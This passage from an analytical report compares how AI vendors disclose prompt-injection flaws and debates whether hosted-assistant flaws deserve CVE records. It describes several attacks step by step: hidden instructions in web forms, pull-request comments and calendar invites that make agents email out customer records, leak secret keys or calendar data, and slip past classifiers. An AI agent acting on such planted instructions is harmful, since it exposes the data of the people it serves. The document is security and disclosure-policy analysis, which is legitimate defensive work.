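Repair times are less useful for comparing the vendors. OpenAI looks faster than Microsoft, but only three of its repair times are known, and the shortest is for a flaw it fixed by removing part of a web address. Microsoft did not say when it finished repairing EchoLeak and CoSnitch, so the times for those two flaws, its longest, are counted to the day it published. Microsoft's quickest known repair, for ReLeak's code-interpreter flaw, took no longer than OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak.

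Google gave its finders a detailed reply in one case, but it is not known to have done the same for GeminiJack. Anthropic's refusal to fix Desktop Extensions is also a single case, since it reversed its other rejection within days. Zenity reported that several other vendors had refused to act on its AgentFlayer findings, so Anthropic is not the only vendor to refuse.

### Capsule Security's reports to Microsoft and Salesforce

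When cases come from different finders, differences in disclosure may be due to the finders rather than the vendors. It is better to compare how different vendors handled the same kind of flaw reported by the same finder.

Capsule Security found two flaws in tools that companies use to build AI agents. Attackers could exploit both by typing text into a form, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). In ShareLeak, the attacker filled in a comment field on a SharePoint form, and an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio mistook the text for its own instructions. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and emailed them out.

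PipeLeak worked against Agentforce, the agent platform of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. An attacker submitted hidden instructions through a company's website form for potential customers, known as leads. When an employee later asked the agent to review the attacker's entry, the agent emailed out the details of many other leads.

Microsoft fixed ShareLeak on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule's report, according to Claw Times, a small news site. The vulnerability record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week later, 83 days before Capsule went public on 15 April. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.5. GCVE's copy of the record is tagged for hosted services and describes an attacker who can "view sensitive information". It doesn't mention a form or an email, so an administrator who read it in January could not have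 recognised the attack from it.

Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the exfiltration method "configuration-specific" because customers could require human approval. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later fixed "the specific scenario described" and turned on approval by default for emails that agents send. If so, Salesforce conceded much of Capsule's point. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also says both companies fixed their products.

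PipeLeak has no known CVE, although CSO Online describes it as the "critical" one of the pair. Salesforce's argument was a reason to publish a notice, because customers who knew about the attack could have turned on approval before the default changed. The pair supports the contrast between Microsoft and other vendors, but it is only one example.

Claw Times adds that Microsoft's patch did not fully stop the theft. CSO Online, describing the original attack, reports that data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged something suspicious. Claw Times may have misread the same finding, so its claim about the patch is unconfirmed.

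### Noma's and Zenity's reports

Noma Security, which found GeminiJack, also reported a flaw called ForcedLeak, with a score of 9.4, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Here too, the attacker used a form for new leads. The agent put customer data into an image request to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses (Particle.news). The domain's registration had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5.

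Salesforce began enforcing a stricter list by 8 September, 42 days after the report, and Noma published on 25 September. Neither ForcedLeak nor GeminiJack has a known CVE, so Google and Salesforce seem to have acted alike. Salesforce had blocked one way of sending data out, but Capsule later got in through the same kind of form and sent the data out by email.

In its AgentFlayer research, Zenity attacked ChatGPT and an agent built with Copilot Studio. Zenity says in an article carried by the Cloud Security Alliance that Microsoft rated the Copilot Studio flaw critical and fixed it within two months. The fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that recognised Zenity's malicious text. Whether the flaw received a CVE is unconfirmed. If it did not, Microsoft broke its 2024 promise to publish critical cloud flaws.

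### Coding agents at Anthropic, Google and GitHub

Microsoft's GitHub responded much like Anthropic and Google when all three received similar reports. Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked coding agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something changes in a software project. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the method, which Guan calls "Comment and Control".

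The attacker wrote instructions into a comment or the title of a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The agent read them, found secret keys in the environment where it was running, and posted the keys on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. Anthropic's and Google's agents started without any action by the victim, but a developer had to assign the attacker's request to GitHub's Copilot Agent first.

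| Vendor and tool | Reported | Days to fix | Bounty | Known repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | 39 | $100 | Blocked one command | None known |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | Unconfirmed | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | None known |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | 24 | $500 | Unconfirmed | None known |

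The dates come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a third-party summary. According to SecurityWeek, Guan thinks the Anthropic and Google fixes left the underlying problem in place because the agents still had more tools than they needed. He did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 after learning that the attack could steal more kinds of key. It then expanded the security advice in its documentation instead of publishing an advisory. Anthropic paid Guan $100, the amount its later bounty rules offer for reports that lead it to document a risk, so it may have treated the flaw as a risk to warn about, despite the score.

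GitHub first said it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it. It later paid Guan but classed the flaw as a known architectural limitation. GitHub took the report through HackerOne, whereas reports about Microsoft 365 Copilot go to the Microsoft Security Response Center. The practice of publishing flaws may therefore be specific to the Center and not shared by every business Microsoft owns, though this inference rests on one GitHub case.

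A CVE would have been more useful here than for EchoLeak, because some developers keep their projects on an old version of an agent and need to know when to replace it. But not every project was exposed. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that, in at least some configurations, GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project.

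Anthropic handled a second set of reports differently. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, all running in the vendors' own GitHub projects. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.

Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* describes three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub tool, each found after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. In one, a checker treated an option in a command as harmless text, but the computer read it as the name of a program and ran that program. In another, the researcher, Meged, extracted secrets through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

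Anthropic may have assigned the identifier because the checker had an ordinary programming mistake, which is easy to describe in a CVE record. It had also become a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July, though the date it assigned the identifier is unconfirmed. Google scored its own flaw 10 and redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. It is also unconfirmed whether Google or OpenAI assigned identifiers for Novee's findings.

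### Counting the records

Three public lists give different vulnerability totals for Microsoft 365 Copilot. CVELogic's *microsoft 365_copilot CVE Vulnerabilities (10)* had ten records in June 2026. stack.watch counted 14 for the first months of 2026 alone, and Radical Notion's *Microsoft 365 copilot Vulnerabilities* gives 57 since 2021.

The lists differ partly because a product name can cover unrelated software. For example, vuln.today files a Windows memory error and a flaw in Microsoft's graphics software under Microsoft 365 Copilot.

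Counting individual records works better. Microsoft published at least 24 Copilot records from June 2025 to November 2026. CVELogic's list adds CVE-2026-41090, and adding ShareLeak brings the total to 26. Three of these concern software on phones, which leaves about 23 for the hosted assistants and the tools for building them.

| Vendor's hosted assistants | Known CVE records | Publicised flaws with no known CVE |
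|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 23 | At least 2, with 2 more unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Up to 2 | At least 4 |
| Google | None known | At least 2 |
| Anthropic | None known | At least 1 |

The count includes two OpenAI records, which cve.yack.one lists under ChatGPT and Operator. Two is an upper limit because the count excludes installed software, and the ChatGPT record may concern an installed app. The Operator record dates from July 2025, four months before OpenAI set out its policy on server-side flaws. One of the excluded records, NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that could expose browsing history, and includes an instruction to upgrade.

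OpenAI's low count omits the four connector flaws, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT has had few flaws. The count reflects OpenAI's policy at least as much as the security of its products. The safety bounty could lower the count further if OpenAI doesn't treat the thefts reported there as security flaws.

Microsoft's high count also does not show that Copilot is the least secure. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), the vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a naming programme and argued that rising totals partly reflect better detection. Microsoft also publishes routinely. GCVE counts 4,926 records from Microsoft in 180 days, across all its products, so a Copilot flaw adds little work. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less practice at publishing these records.

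### What could distort the comparison

The table includes only published cases. Microsoft publishes some flaws that its own employees found, while OpenAI's policy leaves such flaws out, so two equally flawed products could have different totals. A flaw would also be missing from the table if its finder accepted a reward and kept quiet.

The flaws also differ in severity, and the scores do not measure it consistently. LayerX itself assigned the 10.0 score for the Claude extensions. Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The products range from a consumer chatbot to agents that companies build themselves, whose risk depends partly on the customer's settings. Salesforce could argue that its customers had a choice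 about approval, while Microsoft 365 Copilot users had no choice about image links.

Vendors can write to affected companies directly or post notices that only administrators can see, so business customers may know more than the public. "None known" in the table does not rule out such private notices, and any from Microsoft might have included more detail than its public records.

Most of the finders sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have reason to present each flaw as serious and each vendor's response as inadequate. A CVE number from the vendor also helps them commercially. *CVE-2026-21520*, a database page about ShareLeak, lists a news report that mentions the flaw's number in its coverage of Capsule's public launch with $7 million in funding. If finders value CVE numbers, they may prefer to examine products from vendors that assign them, which would increase Microsoft's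 total further.

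## Should a prompt injection flaw in a hosted assistant get a CVE?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published no known CVE records for most of the attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They could defend this by arguing that following a stranger's instructions is a known limit of language models, so there is no flaw to list. Or they could accept that there was a flaw but argue that a record helps nobody once the vendor has repaired its own servers.

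### The case for calling it a limitation

Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, found that targeted training helps models handle these attacks but does not protect them well enough (Help Net Security, 2026, *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*).

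CVE records traditionally describe flaws that are much better defined than prompt injection. Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, that the older classifications assume a defect with a clear cause, steps that reproduce it, affected versions, and a vendor that can fix it. An injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and its cause may lie in the model, the search step, the assistant's tools or the customer's settings.

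Engineers can check ordinary software against a specification. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an assistant's specification as, roughly, to respond helpfully to whatever the user types. Someone who makes an assistant misbehave may have found something the model has always done and the vendor does not know how to fix.

The best argument against assigning CVEs to these flaws is that a record could mislead customers. Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated EchoLeak, and an administrator could easily take this to mean that Copilot no longer obeys instructions hidden in email. A year later, Cato's ReLeak emails again got past Microsoft's classifiers. If vendors published a record for every injection and marked it fixed after blocking one route, the catalogue would give a false impression of progress. It could also grow quickly. HackerOne figures cited by tianpan.co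 show that prompt injection findings rose by 540% in 2025.

### The case for calling it a vulnerability

EchoLeak, which Ravia describes as a chain of traditional and AI vulnerabilities, also depended on gaps in Copilot's link filter and its list of permitted sites. Engineers can fix both faults completely without changing the model. Few people would have called it a limitation of email if a webmail program had leaked messages because of the same faults.

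Vendors can sometimes repair design weaknesses, too. Noma called GeminiJack an architectural weakness, and according to Help Net Security, Google later separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise.

Miggo's attack on Gemini is a harder case because it did not need a broken filter. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) explains that the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the instructions, summarised the user's private meetings for a day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could see the new event.

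Gemini moved the data with an ordinary feature that worked as designed. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, concluded that vulnerabilities "now live in language, context, and AI behavior at runtime". No line of code was defective, which those who consider prompt injection a limitation could say proves their point. But Google had decided whether and when Gemini could create calendar events, and it could change those conditions even though it could not make the model immune to injection. The Hacker News reports that the problem has been addressed, though what Google changed is unconfirmed.

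The two sides disagree partly because one is judging the model, which nobody can fully repair, and the other is judging the product built around it. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks, not models. It counts susceptibility to adversarial inputs among the statistical behaviours of models, along with bias and memorised data, and says developers must deal with these when they design an application. Ravia reports that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. By NVIDIA's reasoning, GPT-4 would get no CVE for being easy to mislead, but Copilot could get one for letting that lead to theft.

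The CVE Program has been moving in the same direction. Its AI working group, formed in August 2024, was still drafting a position when the board met in January 2025, according to CVE Program minutes. By October the group had a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, with prompt injection as one of its main subjects. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications that use models, according to later minutes. It is unconfirmed whether the group has published the playbook.

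Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions is that an injection that only evades detection should generally not get a CVE, but one that causes a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can. This fits the programme's rule on imperfect defences. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent would all be in the second category because they exposed a victim's private data.

How to classify these flaws is also unsettled. The weakness catalogue Microsoft used to classify EchoLeak now has a class for prompt injection. Its guidance, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, warns that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, because the program trusted a third-party source it should not have trusted. This might be why Microsoft used two broader classes for EchoLeak, but the company has given no reason.

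A vendor can also answer the objection about false reassurance by stating in the CVE record which attack route it has closed and that outside text can still mislead the model. Microsoft included neither statement in the EchoLeak record.

### Where vendors draw the line

Microsoft settled its position before EchoLeak, announcing severity criteria for AI flaws in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Andrew Paverd, who worked on the criteria, said in a Microsoft (2024) podcast that a bug bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug.

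Microsoft's current criteria rate a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do to another user. An injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important, one level lower, if the victim has to click at least once. Microsoft does not treat extracting the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability.

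Under these criteria, EchoLeak is clearly Critical. SearchLeak and CoSnitch both needed a click, so they would normally be Important, but Microsoft labelled them Critical. Microsoft calls the criteria guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the higher label. The label mattered because Microsoft's 2024 promise covers only critical cloud flaws. Had it rated these two Important, it could have repaired them without publishing a record.

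In January 2026 the engineer John Russell published four issues in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities, according to the security company TecnetOne. In one, direct and indirect prompt injection exposed the system prompt. Russell also got a forbidden type of file past Copilot's upload check by encoding it, and ran commands inside Copilot's sandbox.

Russell's best evidence was his report that Claude had refused all the same methods, which suggests that Copilot's behaviour was not an unavoidable limit of language models. Microsoft's best answer was that nobody else was harmed. A person who extracts the system prompt gets Microsoft's own text, and one who runs commands in their own sandbox attacks only their own session. Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules also exclude injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

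Microsoft applied its published rules consistently, and they are sensible for deciding what goes into a public catalogue. But a harmless weakness can become part of a harmful chain, so a vendor still needs to keep track of the reports it dismisses. Later in 2026, Cato showed that code running in a Copilot sandbox could send data to an outside server, although this was not necessarily the sandbox Russell had used.

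GitHub excludes prompt injection, including instructions hidden in comments and files, from its bounty program because it already knows about the technique. For its coding agent, though, it also considers what boundary the attacker crossed, and wants reports to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or that its changes went in without the required review.

Vendors can also keep a flaw out of the catalogue by blaming the customer's settings. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes misconfigurations and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which strengthen a backup layer of protection. Salesforce made an argument about configuration in response to PipeLeak, as did Anthropic in response to LayerX's calendar attack. The argument is fair when a customer has deliberately turned off a protection, but much weaker when the risky setting is the default, because the vendor chose it. In January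 2025 the CVE Program's board listed a proposed vote on letting CNAs assign identifiers for insecure default configurations, but the outcome is unconfirmed.

### Who is helped if nobody has to act?

Alexander's question about the hosted customer database, which its vendor fixes for everyone at once, is the strongest challenge to Microsoft's policy. The CVE Program's board evidently saw a problem too, since in January 2025 it proposed a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and what it called "no-action CVEs".

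It is unconfirmed whether any customer did anything because of the EchoLeak record. What the record made possible is easier to judge.

A company that learns its assistant was vulnerable to data theft may want to check whether anyone exploited the flaw. EchoLeak's CVE record gave companies a reason to check but almost no information to help them do it, so anyone who wanted to search old mailboxes had to rely on Ravia's article. A vendor could put the same information in a CVE record, since the description is free text. A CVE record can therefore help customers look for past attacks, but only if the vendor writes more than Microsoft did. Such a record would have been even more useful for ShadowLeak, which left no trace on the customer's network.

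A buyer comparing assistants could use each vendor's CVE records to decide what to ask, but simply counting the CVEs would mislead them. For example, they could ask Microsoft whether it has now closed the Bing relay for every Copilot product, though they would know about the relay only from the finders' articles.

Keller argues that without a CVE identifier, findings end up scattered across blogs and individual notices, and companies struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. His employer sells vulnerability management software, so it benefits from a well-organised catalogue. But the problem is real, as Radware's two differing accounts of ShadowLeak show.

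Crediting the finder is the weakest reason for a CVE. EchoLeak's CVE record credits nobody, and Aim got far more attention from its own article. Security companies with marketing departments don't need the catalogue to get noticed, but an independent researcher might. OpenAI offers to credit finders in any advisory or release notes it publishes and on its page of CVEs, so if it fixes a server-side flaw without publishing anything, there is nowhere for it to credit the finder.

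Public counts of AI flaws vary widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found only four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all of them prompt injections, and 13 in 2025 by the time it was written. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. It found that about 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI, and that about two-thirds of those were traditional flaws.

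The two counts differ mainly because Fluency included only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and left out most secondary tools. Inconsistent wording in the records also makes flaws harder to count, since a search of Microsoft's descriptions for "AI" would find EchoLeak but miss SearchLeak. The CVE catalogue can't show whether assistants are becoming safer, because its descriptions are inconsistent and it leaves out most hosted assistants.

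The CVE Program does not require CNAs to publish a CVSS score, so a vendor can issue a CVE record without rating the flaw's severity. Microsoft did publish a score for EchoLeak, which let outsiders see where the National Vulnerability Database disagreed. ShadowLeak has no vendor score, and the only known score for the flaw in Claude's Desktop Extensions is LayerX's.

The best argument for a CVE record that requires no customer action is that it puts the vendor's claim in public, where others can date, check and contradict it. A statement to a journalist, like the ones OpenAI and Microsoft gave, is harder to find later and easier for the vendor to leave vague.

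### The cost to patch teams

Administrators already receive far more CVE records than they can read. Infosecurity Magazine, citing figures from Jerry Gamblin, reported that CNAs were publishing about 174 a day by April 2026, up from 132 a day in 2025. Gamblin expected 70,135 for all of 2026. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not show whether an organisation should deal with it first.

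Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. Customers have nothing to fix in a hosted flaw, so that time is wasted unless the CVE record leads to a useful check. Automated tools add to the problem, as happened when EchoLeak's exploitation estimate rose.

Hosted assistants add very few records by comparison, however. Microsoft published roughly 23 for its hosted Copilot products over 18 months, fewer than CNAs publish in a typical four hours. A patch team would hardly notice if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published as many. The burden would be larger if every cloud company published every minor flaw, but nobody in this dispute is proposing that.

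The column in Microsoft's guide and the tag for hosted services are imperfect filters, but they also remove most of the work that Alexander worries about. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability coordination at CISA, argued in August 2026 that organisations cannot treat every vulnerability the same way, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*. She also expected the programme to find a way to cope with the volume.

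Thin records, such as the four Copilot ones with identical descriptions, are a more serious objection to assigning CVEs than the number of records. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for CVE records to show how vulnerabilities combine into an attack when the combination affects the real risk. EchoLeak was such a case, but its record describes the whole chain in one sentence.

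### Would another kind of notice work better?

A private message to administrators could be more useful to a business than any public record. The vendor could include details that would be inappropriate to publish, such as whether it had found suspicious emails in the customer's mailboxes and which questions had made the assistant retrieve them. But people with personal accounts have no administrator to receive the message, and a company choosing between assistants would never see it. Outsiders also could not check whether the vendor had sent it to everyone affected.

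A release note, a vendor's public list of changes to a product, would reach more people. It would have suited OpenAI's repair of AgentForger, where users had reason to look for agents they had not created. But release notes mostly announce new features, and nobody outside the vendor scores or corrects them. An administrator looking for security problems a year later would have to read them all.

In system cards, AI developers describe a new model and how they tested it. They can include how often test injections succeeded, which would help customers understand the general weakness that the limitation side describes. But a system card covers a model at its release, so a Copilot customer could not learn from it that strangers might have been able to read their mail last spring.

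Incident databases can fill some gaps in the CVE catalogue. The Copilot attack that Rehberger made public in 2024 seems never to have had a CVE, but the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for it, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024). According to the entry, Microsoft has not disclosed the details of its fix.

The monitor's entries are less reliable than a good advisory. AI writes the summaries, and the OECD warns that people should not report them as its official view. The entry for SearchLeak, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, classifies the flaw as an incident that caused real harm, on the grounds that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited". It gives no evidence that anyone other than Varonis's researchers exploited the flaw. A reader could conclude that criminals had stolen mail through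 SearchLeak, which is not known to be true.

None of these notices gives a flaw an identifier that the whole industry recognises. A vendor could link to them from a CVE record to supply what the record leaves out.

### Proposals for change

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. Researchers would fill in a standard report. AI companies would run broadly scoped disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. New infrastructure would pass reports on to everyone affected by the same flaw.

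The wide scope would have spared Rehberger the argument over whether his report on Claude's file tools concerned safety or security. Passing reports on would help with attacks that work against several vendors, such as data theft through images. But Longpre and colleagues mainly want to get reports to the companies that can act on them. Even if their system worked well, customers might not learn about fixes to hosted services unless the companies also agreed to publish.

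Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, made a different proposal on 15 January 2026. It suggested a centre where organisations would share information about threats to AI, modelled on those that already exist in some industries, according to the security blog Rootshell (2026). Like many of the companies that find these flaws, Palo Alto sells protection against them. The centre could circulate details that a vendor would not want to publish while an attack still worked. If only members received them, small customers and the public would gain little.

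The easiest reform would be for the CVE Program to finish its guidance on AI flaws and recommend that a record for a hosted service give the dates of exposure, the type of attack and whether the vendor looked for signs of exploitation. The current rules for CNAs already allow all of this. A recommendation would not force companies to publish records, but it would make the ones they do publish more useful.

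### Does European law require a report?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send them a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users.

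It is unclear whether this covers a hosted assistant. The Act applies to products and to their "remote data processing", meaning processing on the manufacturer's servers that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A service that people use only through a browser would generally fall outside the Act, and a separate EU law on network security, NIS2, covers cloud providers. But Copilot and ChatGPT also come as phone and computer apps that can do very little without the vendor's servers, so on a plain reading the Act covers those servers. The same flaw might then fall under the Act for someone using the app but not for someone using the website, though regulators may take a different view.

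Even if the Act had applied in 2025, Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak. Vendors must report a vulnerability when they have reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited it, and the only people known to have exploited EchoLeak were Aim's researchers. The Act also requires reports of severe security incidents, but Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

EU data protection law works in a similar way. A company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer without undue delay if it learns of a breach. If Microsoft had found that someone had used EchoLeak to steal a customer's mail, it would have had to tell that customer, with or without a CVE. But these duties begin only when the vendor learns of an attack, so a vendor that fixes a flaw without finding evidence of theft may have nothing to report. They therefore do not replace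 a public notice of the flaw.
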